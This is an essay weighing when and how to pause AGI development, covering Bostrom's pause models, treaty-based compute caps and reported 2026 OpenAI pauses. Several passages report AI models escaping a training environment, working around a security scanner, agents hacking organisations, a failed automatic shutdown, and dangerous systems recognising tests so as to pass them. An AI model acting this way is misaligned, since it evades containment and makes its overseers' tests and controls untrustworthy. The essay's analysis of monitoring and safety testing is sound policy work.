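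Developing tests takes research and access to the systems being tested, because a test designed for one system may miss the faults of a more capable one. Tests of ability already face this problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities AI systems use to speed up AI research are getting harder to measure.

### Bostrom's case for a late, short pause

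Bostrom builds the importance of access into a model with several phases. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems and theories, so safety improves at a moderate rate. Once the system is ready, they can experiment on it, watch how it fails as they slowly raise its abilities, and use it to help with the research. Progress then goes through four phases:

1. For a few weeks or months, it is very rapid.
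2. For about a year, it is slower but still fast, because researchers have already made the easiest improvements.
3. For several years, it returns to roughly the rate before AGI.
4. After that, it is very slow, and depends on fundamental research or new kinds of AI system.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk is 40 percent when the system is ready. It then falls at 80 percent a year for three months, 30 percent a year for the next twelve months, 5 percent a year for five years, and 1 percent a year after that.

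| Time since the system was ready | Risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 3 months | 27% |
| 15 months | 19% |
| 6 years 3 months | 14% |
| 16 years 3 months | 13% |

The first 15 months of waiting remove 21 percentage points of risk, and the next 15 years remove fewer than six. With the death rates from Bostrom's basic model, the best pause is 15 months. It would be three months if the risk started at 5 percent, and just over six years if it started at 90 percent. In the last phase, the risk falls by 1 percent a year and takes about 69 years to halve, so the effect is nearly the same as that of a risk floor.

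Bostrom's scenarios usually call for a pause of months or a few years before launch. If the death rate before launch fell to the level he expects from superintelligence, the pause would be longer, but not dramatically, partly because most of the safety gains would come early and partly because he discounts later years by 3 percent. A discount rate of 1.5 percent lengthens the wait, especially when the risk starts high.

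He also calculates what happens if people can choose how quickly to reach AGI. In many cases they do best by speeding up, because safety progress is fastest once the system exists. He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

This advice depends on people being able to study the system safely before they launch it. In Bostrom's model all the AI risk comes at the launch, but a system could escape from the laboratory while researchers are testing it. Using it to speed up safety research also requires trusting its work before anyone knows whether it is trustworthy. The burst of progress would also be uneven, because a finished system would help researchers understand its behaviour but wouldn't give parliaments or rival governments more time to prepare.

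Delaying only the handover would avoid some of these problems, because researchers would have access to the systems and institutions would have time. This would work only while people could still actually switch the systems off.

#### Waiting for test results

Bostrom's phases assume that people know the risk. In another model, they have to learn about it from tests, and the best plan is to launch after good results and keep working after bad ones, rather than set a launch date in advance.

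When the system is first ready, its risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Researchers run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing equals the risk at that moment. By the first test, safety work has lowered the average risk from 50 to 40 percent. The estimate then falls to about 24 percent if the system passes and rises to about 64 percent if it fails.

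Such tests are good at identifying terrible systems but poor at comparing fairly safe ones. A system with a 10 percent risk passes 90 percent of its tests, and one with a 20 percent risk passes 80 percent. If those were the only two possibilities and equally likely at the start, six passes in a row would still leave a one-in-three chance that the system had the 20 percent risk.

In most of Bostrom's cases, the expected pause is short. A system that starts out fairly safe usually launches within a year or two, and a more dangerous one launches later. He warns that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

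The model also assumes that the system doesn't recognize the tests. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all systems are safe and pass every test, and the other half are dangerous. One in five dangerous systems recognizes the tests and always passes, while the rest fail half their tests. After ten passes in a row, a system still has a 17 percent chance of being dangerous. Further passes can barely lower this figure, because almost all the systems still passing are either safe or able to recognize the tests. People would need a different kind of evidence, such as an examination of the system's internal workings.

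### Barnett on wasted time and learning by use

Barnett doubts that people would use the extra time well. They might build their own biases into AI systems or protect existing social arrangements, and a slower timetable doesn't guarantee a wiser or kinder successor. This is a good objection to treating time as valuable in itself, but it doesn't show that people would waste all of it. For someone who gives great weight to the future, even a small improvement can justify the delay.

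Barnett also argues that pausing is the wrong way to make technology safe. Planes, cars, elevators and anaesthesia became safer because millions of people used them and engineers fixed the problems that appeared. He thinks abstract thought and narrow laboratory experiments achieved far less. AI seems to him to follow the same pattern, since language models have become better at doing what users want and following their safety guidelines. He sees no evidence that this good behaviour is deceptive.

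The history of planes supports him less than he suggests. In 1954, after two Comet airliners had broken up in flight within months, Britain grounded the fleet. Engineers put a fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked, which showed that repeated flights had weakened it. Flying the planes had revealed the problem, but engineers needed a pause and a laboratory experiment to explain it.

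OpenAI similarly paused its internal use of a model that could work on long tasks, after the model found ways around a security scanner through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI turned such incidents into new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions rather than single ones. Barnett could reply that use had again exposed the problem, and that the model wasn't deceptive because it openly told the user what it was doing. But the case shows that a system can work around people's controls without hiding its intentions, and that a pause can be part of learning by use.

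Learning by use is much less helpful for a handover, because people may be unable to correct the mistakes made in one. Experience with weaker systems is useful, but none of them has ever been in a position to take over the world, so their good behaviour is limited evidence of what a system would do once nobody could stop it.

Barnett could reply that people can approach the handover in steps, first letting AI systems run a company, then perhaps a hospital network or a city. Each step would provide evidence while people could still reverse it. This would make the final step less uncertain, but only if people had time to learn from one step before taking the next. A commenter called titotal agrees that society learns by adapting to technology, but told Barnett that adapting is harder when change is very fast. Learning by use is a good argument against keeping AI in the laboratory, but it also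 favours a slow handover.

### What the pauses of 2026 changed

Since Barnett published his essay in January 2026, OpenAI has paused some of its work twice over safety. The evidence from these pauses is about how well a company can contain, watch and stop its systems. It doesn't show whether a civilization run by those systems would be worth having, because a system that never tried to escape could still be a terrible successor.

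#### August

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI found that its unreleased model Astra might be capable of extremely dangerous cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while researchers carried out smaller ones. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety.

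The company made several changes:

- It put stronger barriers between its models and the internet, designed so that one broken barrier wouldn't be enough for an escape.
- It extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. Detectors watch a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators.
- Staff who receive a top-priority alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and otherwise are expected to pause the activity.
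- It began using its main alignment techniques at more stages of training.

Monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers, so safety still requires extra computing after a pause ends.

These improvements came within weeks, which fits Bostrom's prediction of rapid progress once researchers have a capable system to work on. But many required engineering and computing power rather than new discoveries. For example, OpenAI could have monitored more of its training before the Hugging Face attack. A company that is catching up on precautions can improve quickly for a while, but that pace is weak evidence of how fast it will solve problems that nobody yet understands.

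The announcement gives no measure of how much the alignment work improved the models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Anthropic argued at the time that its safeguards prevented behaviour that might require a pause. By late September it had admitted that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked three organisations.

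#### September

On September 20, about a month after OpenAI announced its new safeguards, one of its research models escaped a restricted training environment. The model found a gap in the system that filters internet addresses and used it to ask an outside chatbot for help with a research question, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

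The quick alert suggests that monitoring worked well, at least this time, but the failed shutdown shows that an added safeguard may not work. The incident also illustrates the danger in Bostrom's advice to reach AGI quickly and then study it, because this model escaped during training, long before any launch. Its goal was harmless, but a more capable system with a worse goal might have used those two and a half hours to do lasting damage.

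OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. It decided not to resume training the model that had escaped, and planned a new training run with more alignment work. The delay therefore did more than postpone the same gamble, because the new run would produce a different system, but the decision doesn't show how much safer that system would be.

The pause ended on October 1. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage of a model's life, with isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protections against misuse after release. Frontier training now takes place without an internet connection, and OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). That would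 be much faster than two and a half hours. But the 35 seconds begin only when a person or another program gives the order, and a more capable model might prevent them from giving it.

OpenAI now says that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be "safety cases", detailed arguments from evidence used in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that anyone can yet make safety cases as rigorous for AI. If each new level of ability brings new kinds of behaviour, some of the evidence about one system won't apply to the next.

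### When capabilities improve faster than safety

In the models of Bostrom and Binder, safety research steadily lowers the risk of a launch. In practice, companies also use the time to build more capable systems, which may be more dangerous. Suppose safety research halves the risk from any given system every two years, while greater ability doubles the risk from the newest system every two years. The newest system is then equally risky however long people wait. If abilities start growing twice as fast and safety research doesn't speed up, the risk from the newest system grows by about 41 percent a year.

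AI abilities have been growing faster. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to a summary of the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic is improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributes 80 percent of the current speed-up to help from AI. The speed-up could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times if they include models from other companies.

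The evidence is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR's estimate doesn't show how fast safety is improving. AI may speed up some safety work just as much, especially in security, where it is often clear whether an attack succeeded. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon. But much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and researchers have no such answers to check against when they ask whether a machine feels anything or whether its values would still be good after a thousand years. If AI speeds up work on abilities more than work on these questions, each year without a pause could leave people less ready for a handover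 than the year before.

Judging the risk from present systems is also difficult. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated AI research didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outside reviewer with access to private data can thus improve the evidence for a launch decision within months, but neither review shows that the models became safer during that time.

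Faster AI research could also make a late pause more productive, because advanced systems might do years of safety work in a few months. But people would have to start the pause in time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calculates by simply extending METR's trend that AI systems may be less than a year from fully taking over their own improvement. He acknowledges that the estimates may be wrong or progress may meet an obstacle. If he is right, the brief period that Bostrom considers best for a pause could begin in 2027.

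## What enforcing a delay would take and how it could go wrong

A pause needs someone who can stop AI development and keep it stopped. Bostrom compares a pause by a leading company that uses up its lead, a moratorium in one country and an international ban. The stricter forms can last longer, but they give more power to whoever enforces them.

### A company spends its lead

A company that reaches AGI before its rivals can spend some or all of its lead on extra precautions and still launch first. This delay needs no new law or inspectors. It ends by itself when a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. If the danger is clear by then, the competitor might agree to stop as well, perhaps after pressure from its government.

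Such a pause would probably be short. Bostrom writes that it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead amounts to a few months. A few months could still be valuable if, as in his model, safety improves fastest just after a system is ready. But by the end of the pause the competitor would have its own system, possibly as dangerous as the leader's was at first. The leader's caution would make the world safer only if the leader shared what it had learned, or if its system could keep the competitor's from doing harm.

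### One country stops

A government can make every company on its territory delay, and for longer than any of them would choose. Bostrom thinks it matters how the law comes about, because officials who act on technical advice can lift a moratorium when the advice changes, while a government that owed its position to a mass movement against AI would find that harder. Instead of a ban, a government could allow any launch that meets a safety standard. That may be better in theory, but it is difficult to write sensible criteria that are precise enough.

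Many governments would want to exempt national security work from the delay. AI work would then move from companies to the armed forces, where Bostrom expects more emphasis on destructive uses, less openness and perhaps less competent alignment research. A small group inside the government would also have a better chance of using AI to seize power.

If one country paused AI development, others wouldn't have to. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years, set out what a delay would require in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate there that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A deal between the United States and China with no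 enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years before someone else reached the same point. A national moratorium could therefore give researchers time for some urgent tests, but not the decades that better institutions or a theory of consciousness might take.

### A treaty against superintelligence

MIRI proposes enforcing a delay through a treaty, which Scher and colleagues have published as a full draft with commentary. The United States and China would lead it through a joint council and try to bring in every other country. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a global moratorium, based partly on the treaties against nuclear and chemical weapons, but the MIRI draft is much more detailed.

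The main limits apply to computing power. AI companies measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The draft sets these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Training a new model with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
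| Training a new model with fewer than 10^22 operations | Allowed freely |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. The treaty would let people keep using such models but forbid training new ones that large. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

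Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, they would need about four years to perform 10^24 operations, so a cheat with one small, hidden cluster would make slow progress. The same cluster could perform 10^22 operations in about two weeks.

Enforcement would have several parts:

- Police and intelligence agencies would look for existing chips, using sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers.
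- Officials would track every new AI chip from the factory onward.
- Inspectors would have continuous access to data centres, at least until engineers could build tamper-resistant monitors into the chips.
- Governments would ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide, and would interview researchers to check that they were complying.
- Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and could face sanctions. If those failed, members could use other means to disrupt a dangerous project.

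The ban could last for decades. Conditions for lifting it might include a consensus among researchers about how to align superintelligence, years of success with easier alignment problems, and a single development project that the whole world could monitor. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and carry some risk of authoritarian abuse. They say the political will for it doesn't exist yet, and suggest building up to it in stages.

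### Why control would have to reach smaller machines

A fixed limit on computing power becomes weaker over time because researchers find more efficient ways to train AI. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months. That is roughly a threefold reduction each year, the figure Scher and colleagues use. The table shows what this would mean for a hidden cluster of 16 H100s if progress continued at the same rate.

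| Years of progress | Operations needed to match a 10^24 run today | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 4 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 5 months |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 18 days |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^21 | 2 days |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10^19 | 36 minutes |

By the tenth year, a single H100 could do the work overnight, not counting any improvement in chips. But Ho and colleagues thought the halving time could be from 5 to 14 months, so the hundredfold fall that takes about four years in the table could take between three and eight.

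The same trend would eventually bring the computation needed to train a superintelligence below the treaty's limit. Suppose training one would take 10^28 operations with present methods (an invented figure). After about eight and a half years of progress it would take 10^24, which the rule on training would allow. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limits until they covered ordinary computers in people's homes. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

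This is why they propose banning the research. If the methods stop improving, the limits can stay where they are and inspectors won't need to enter people's homes. But a single discovery could upset the plan. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computing power needed about sevenfold, which is close to two years of ordinary progress.

Scher and colleagues believed in 2025 that only thousands or tens of thousands of people had the skills to contribute to such research, few enough for governments to keep track of. But AI systems now do part of the work, so someone with modest skills and a good AI agent might make a discovery that once needed an expert. The draft treaty concentrates on training, but Scher and colleagues warn that once AI can do much of AI research, governments would also have to control how people use existing models, which would require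 much more intrusive measures.

That conflicts with Bostrom's advice to reach AGI quickly and then pause. Researchers may learn most from a late pause, but it would be the hardest to enforce. By then, enforcers would have to find more chips, and perhaps secret government data centres, and suppress better AI methods. The dangerous system would also already exist, so thieves could copy it.

### Would enforcement lead to tyranny?

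Sutton warned in general terms that central control of AI would turn authoritarian, and Barnett applies that warning to a pause. He expects that as AI becomes part of the whole economy, stopping its progress would take a great deal of coercion and surveillance. He thinks the controls would be far more burdensome than those on nuclear weapons, because nearly all businesses need computers and few need enriched uranium. He would rather give AI systems legal rights and a peaceful place in society, and restrain anyone, human or machine, who threatens violence.

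Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes how far such controls might go. He imagined that physicists had discovered an easy way to make an atomic bomb from common materials. Some people would use it, so civilization could survive only if governments could stop almost every attempt in advance. He illustrated this with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI programs search the recordings for signs of forbidden work, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He didn't recommend building it, and warned that a government could use it to make its own rule permanent. Superintelligence that anyone could train at home would pose a similar problem if it were dangerous enough. So the longer a ban lasts while training methods keep improving, the closer its enforcement has to come to the panopticon.

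The economist Bryan Caplan explains why a regime like that might never fall. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), he argues that past totalitarian states changed partly because new leaders lost faith in the system and partly because freer countries nearby were visibly richer. Life-extending medicine could keep the old leaders in power, and a world government would have no freer, richer neighbours. Caplan guessed that there was a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. His estimate was 25 percent if all countries united under one government, and 0.1 percent if the number of countries didn't fall.

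Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance that future AI will cause human extinction at around 10 percent. Suppose a ban would remove this risk completely but would require a world government. By Caplan's guesses, that government would raise the risk of lasting tyranny by 20 percentage points. If the tyranny would be as bad as extinction, the ban would do more harm than good. Someone who thinks people could still have fairly good lives under the tyranny, or that it would eventually fall, should give it less weight. Caplan suspected that permanent totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

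#### A few factories

One reply is that governments can enforce a ban without watching everybody, because advanced chips come from very few suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the chips for training large models, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands. A large data centre also needs as much electricity as a city, which makes it hard to hide. Inspectors would work in chip factories and data centres, and most people would never deal with them.

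This is a strong reply for the first few years of a ban, when a dangerous project would still need thousands of chips. It weakens as methods improve and more countries learn to make advanced chips. The ban on research is meant to keep methods from improving, but enforcing it requires governments to watch people as well as machines. A rule against publishing or even discussing certain ideas would restrict free speech, although it would directly affect fairly few people.

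#### The nuclear precedent

Scher and colleagues point out that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities, controls exports of sensitive technology and restricts the publication of some nuclear research. None of this has turned it into a dictatorship. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has been in force since 1970 and has 191 members, many of them democracies.

But the treaty has not kept nuclear weapons from spreading. India, Pakistan and Israel built them without joining, and North Korea joined and later left. The world has lived with these failures because one more nuclear state is unlikely to end civilization. Scher and colleagues say that nobody can be allowed to build a misaligned superintelligence even once. Nuclear controls therefore show that freedom can survive a regime that sometimes fails, but they don't show that it could survive a regime strict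 enough to tolerate no failures.

#### Power without a ban

Superintelligence could itself lead to tyranny. Scher and colleagues think that if a company built an aligned superintelligence, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with hardly anyone able to restrain them. They consider this a far greater danger to freedom than their treaty. Sutton would prefer to spread the technology widely. According to NUS News, the Openmind Research Institute, which he co-founded, gives away all its research so that no country can dominate it. Openness would help if the main danger were a monopoly, but if any superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, openness would increase the number of people able to start one.

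The draft treaty would also leave the world divided into separate countries, so Caplan's 25 percent estimate doesn't apply to it directly. American and Chinese agencies would check each other, and each government would have reason to expose the other's abuses. Smaller countries would have less protection, because the United States and China would decide how much computing power everyone else could have.

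A ban would also keep governments from getting AGI, which Finnveden and colleagues argue could keep a regime in power for millions of years. This advantage depends on the enforcers obeying their own rules. They would know where all the chips were and could inspect everyone else's, so they would be in the best position to build a superintelligence in secret. Existing AI can also search recordings and messages on a scale that no human police force could match. A treaty that began soon and mostly policed factories and data centres seems less dangerous to freedom than a race to superintelligence, but a ban that had to reach every computer could easily be worse.

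### Delays that leak

An incomplete ban can make matters worse by handing the lead to less careful people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that careful companies would launch a system with a 20 percent risk today or a 10 percent risk after a pause, but that a careless group might launch first during the pause, with a 40 percent risk. The pause would raise the average risk if the careless group had more than a one in three chance of launching first.

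Secret projects also create suspicion. Each country in an agreement would be safest if everybody complied, but might fear being the only one that did. Bostrom warns that some would cheat for this reason and that accusations of cheating could start a conflict. Even campaigning for a pause could speed up a race, by convincing generals and presidents that AI will decide who rules the world. Inspections address the fear of complying alone, which is why Scher and colleagues devote so much of their draft to them.

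#### Overhang

Overhang is the stock of hardware and methods that builds up while a pause prevents anyone from using them. Suppose a five-year pause stops only large training runs. Methods keep improving threefold a year, and the computing that the same money buys grows by 40 percent a year (an invented figure). When the pause ends, a training run with the same budget has about 1,300 times as much effective computing as before.

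Before the pause, the computing power used to train the largest models was growing four- or fivefold a year, according to a 2024 estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. Together with better methods, that made each year's largest training run about 13 times as effective as the last. The 1,300-fold jump therefore equals nearly three years of normal progress. The pause would still leave AI about two years behind where it would have been, but people would face nearly three years of change all at once, with no time to get used to the systems in between. Bostrom considers this riskier than steady progress.

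A pause that also stopped research would produce a much smaller jump. In the same example, better chips alone would make a run about five times as valuable. Even a ban on large runs would probably slow research, because many new methods need large experiments. Regulators could reduce the jump further by raising the limits in small steps at the end of the pause rather than all at once. Overhang is therefore more an objection to badly designed pauses than to pausing in general, though the design that avoids it also demands the most control.

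#### False alarms and backlash

A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people unwilling to accept another when they need it. Warnings can also lose credibility if nobody acts on them and nothing terrible happens. In 2023 more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists called for AI companies to pause for at least six months, but the companies carried on and no catastrophe followed.

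A successful launch is only weak evidence that the warnings were wrong. Someone who thinks a new system is equally likely to have a 10 percent risk or none should, after a successful launch, lower the probability of the 10 percent risk only from 50 to 47 percent, because a system with that risk still succeeds nine times out of ten. Politicians and voters may react much more strongly. But the unheeded letter of 2023 didn't discredit the idea of a pause for good, since OpenAI stopped some of its own training twice in 2026.

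Bostrom lists several more ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm:

- Badly written rules could burden useful products with paperwork and leave the real dangers alone.
- A recession caused by the pause could make people more hostile to one another, because they would be competing over a fixed amount of wealth.
- Some campaigners could turn to violence, and AI could become such a partisan issue that careful policy was impossible.
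- Companies could unite against the campaign, play down the risks and push safety researchers aside.

He gives no probabilities for these and says that even a failed campaign could do some good, for example by increasing funding for safety research. The list is a reason to ask how a particular pause would work before supporting it. Some of the same effects can occur without a pause, though. Companies already have a commercial reason to play down risks, and armed forces are interested in AI whether or not anyone campaigns against it.

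### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

#### The superintelligence ban in Congress

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most far-reaching bill in the United States. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on other advanced AI until a new federal agency has written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that somebody built, and the United States would seek agreements to prevent its development everywhere else.

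The bill defines superintelligence very broadly, as any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" or that people could easily modify to do so. Most researchers would call a system that meets the first condition AGI. The bill might therefore outlaw the expert-level systems that could develop medicines under human supervision during a ten-year delay. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Reason also reports that in November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

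Some people inside the industry support the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who says that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Cappelletti gave the bill little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in November and take over in January, but any bill would still need the signature of President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight, or enough votes to override his veto.

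Sanders had earlier proposed a cruder way to slow AI down. His draft U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. This would be easy to enforce, because nobody can build a data centre in secret for long. But existing data centres could keep running, research could continue, and companies could build abroad.

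Company leaders say they might accept a slowdown that covered everyone. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same, and says Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. These statements commit them to little until someone can check whether the others have stopped.

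#### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's reply

Altman and Brockman's proposal of November 30 to limit superintelligence relies on agreement among companies. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. They value competition because it gives people choice and helps prevent any one group from gaining too much power. But competition also puts a company at a disadvantage if it stops at an agreed limit and others do not.

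Enforcing a limit on AI models requires a way to measure them. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A model that gives each word that actually comes next a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. A better model gives those words higher probabilities and so has a lower perplexity. Companies could therefore agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had adequate safeguards.

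Perplexity has an advantage over the thresholds in MIRI's draft, which count training operations. It measures how good the finished model is, so more efficient training wouldn't let a company pass the limit unnoticed. But a model's abilities also depend on training that has little to do with predicting text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic made this objection on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. He also expects a limit on it to push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This seems a serious problem, because a company could keep a model's perplexity constant and still train it to become much better at hacking or AI research.

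Combining several measures might work better, such as limits on computing power and perplexity along with tests for dangerous abilities. Each would catch some models that the others missed. But nobody could rely on the results unless companies let outsiders examine their models.

#### The United States and China

After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China, in its account, said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part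 in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

None of these announcements limits training or provides for inspectors. Bostrom suggests that the two governments could try a more modest deal than a global ban if their companies were equally advanced and about to build dangerous systems. Both would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors might check that the biggest data centres were idle. Each government would have to admit the other's inspectors to some of its most sensitive sites. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to similar inspections of each other's missile bases in 1987, after about six years of on-and-off negotiations. An AI agreement that took as long would arrive around 2032.

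## Whether astronomical stakes mean never building AI successors

Governments that agreed to delay superintelligence would still have to decide when to end the delay. If the future is as large as Bostrom thinks, a simple argument implies that they should never end it:

1. Even a tiny cut in the risk of a bad succession is worth more than a year's delay.
2. Another year of safety research always cuts the risk a little.
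3. So it is always better to wait another year.
4. So nobody ever builds the successor.

For someone who favours caution because a good successor could fill the galaxies with happy lives, never building one would be a disaster, because those lives would be lost just as surely as if the succession had failed.

### The wine that improves every year

In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock described a similar puzzle, which Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes, about when to drink a bottle of EverBetter Wine. The wine keeps improving forever, so its owner always has a reason to wait another year. But an owner who always waits never drinks any, and would have done better to open the bottle on any day.

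The same problem arises with money. Rendall's *Discounting and the Argument from Demandingness* discusses what the economist Tjalling Koopmans called the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". People who don't discount the future could always do more good by reinvesting their resources, so they would never use them.

Philosophers disagree about what to do when every option has a better alternative. Tucker (2016) reports in *How to think about satisficing* that Pollock and several others think people can rationally pick any very good option, while Roy Sorensen thinks any choice would be irrational.

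Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) describe a crueller version in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*. Donald Trump is in Purgatory, and God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends one day in Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. When the day in Hell ends, God offers him another two days in Heaven for another day in Hell, and keeps repeating the offer. Trump accepts every time and spends eternity in Hell. They say his mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept. A day in Hell is worth it only if he eventually goes to Heaven, just as a year spent making a successor safer is worth it only if somebody eventually builds one.

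A successor also differs from EverBetter Wine in two ways. Its chance of success can't exceed 100 percent, so the yearly improvements must eventually shrink. And during the wait, some other catastrophe could strike and cosmic resources slip out of reach.

### How long the best wait would be

A simple model shows when the improvements become too small to justify waiting. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured its inputs. As in Bostrom's and Binder's models, the risk of a bad launch starts at p0 and falls at a steady rate r. The new input is k, the share of the future's value lost with each year of waiting, from background catastrophe and lost resources combined.

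Compared with an immediate launch that was certain to succeed, a launch after t years is worth:

V(t) = e^(−kt) × (1 − p0 × e^(−rt))

This is highest at:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (r + k) / k]

The formula is Binder's rule with lost resources added to the background risk. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, so that r is about 0.105. The benefit of waiting one more year then shrinks quickly:

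| Years already waited | Risk | Risk removed by one more year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2 percentage points |
| 10 | 7% | 0.7 |
| 20 | 2.4% | 0.24 |
| 30 | 0.85% | 0.085 |
| 50 | 0.1% | 0.01 |

If k is 0.1 percent, waiting is clearly right at first, because a year's delay cuts the risk by two percentage points and loses a thousandth of the future. After about 29 years, another year would lose more than it gained. Some cuts in risk are therefore too small to justify a year's delay, so the first premise of the argument for endless waiting is false.

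The best wait is 51 years if the yearly loss, k, is 0.01 percent, and about 160 years if k is one in a billion. Making k 100,000 times smaller only triples the wait because the risk falls tenfold every 22 years. The 160-year figure also requires a background risk close to zero. Each year of delay may lose as little as one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe, but a civilization on one planet probably has a much higher yearly chance of destroying itself.

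In the formula, k works like a discount rate, but it stands for real losses rather than impatience. So someone who does not discount future lives still has a reason to launch eventually.

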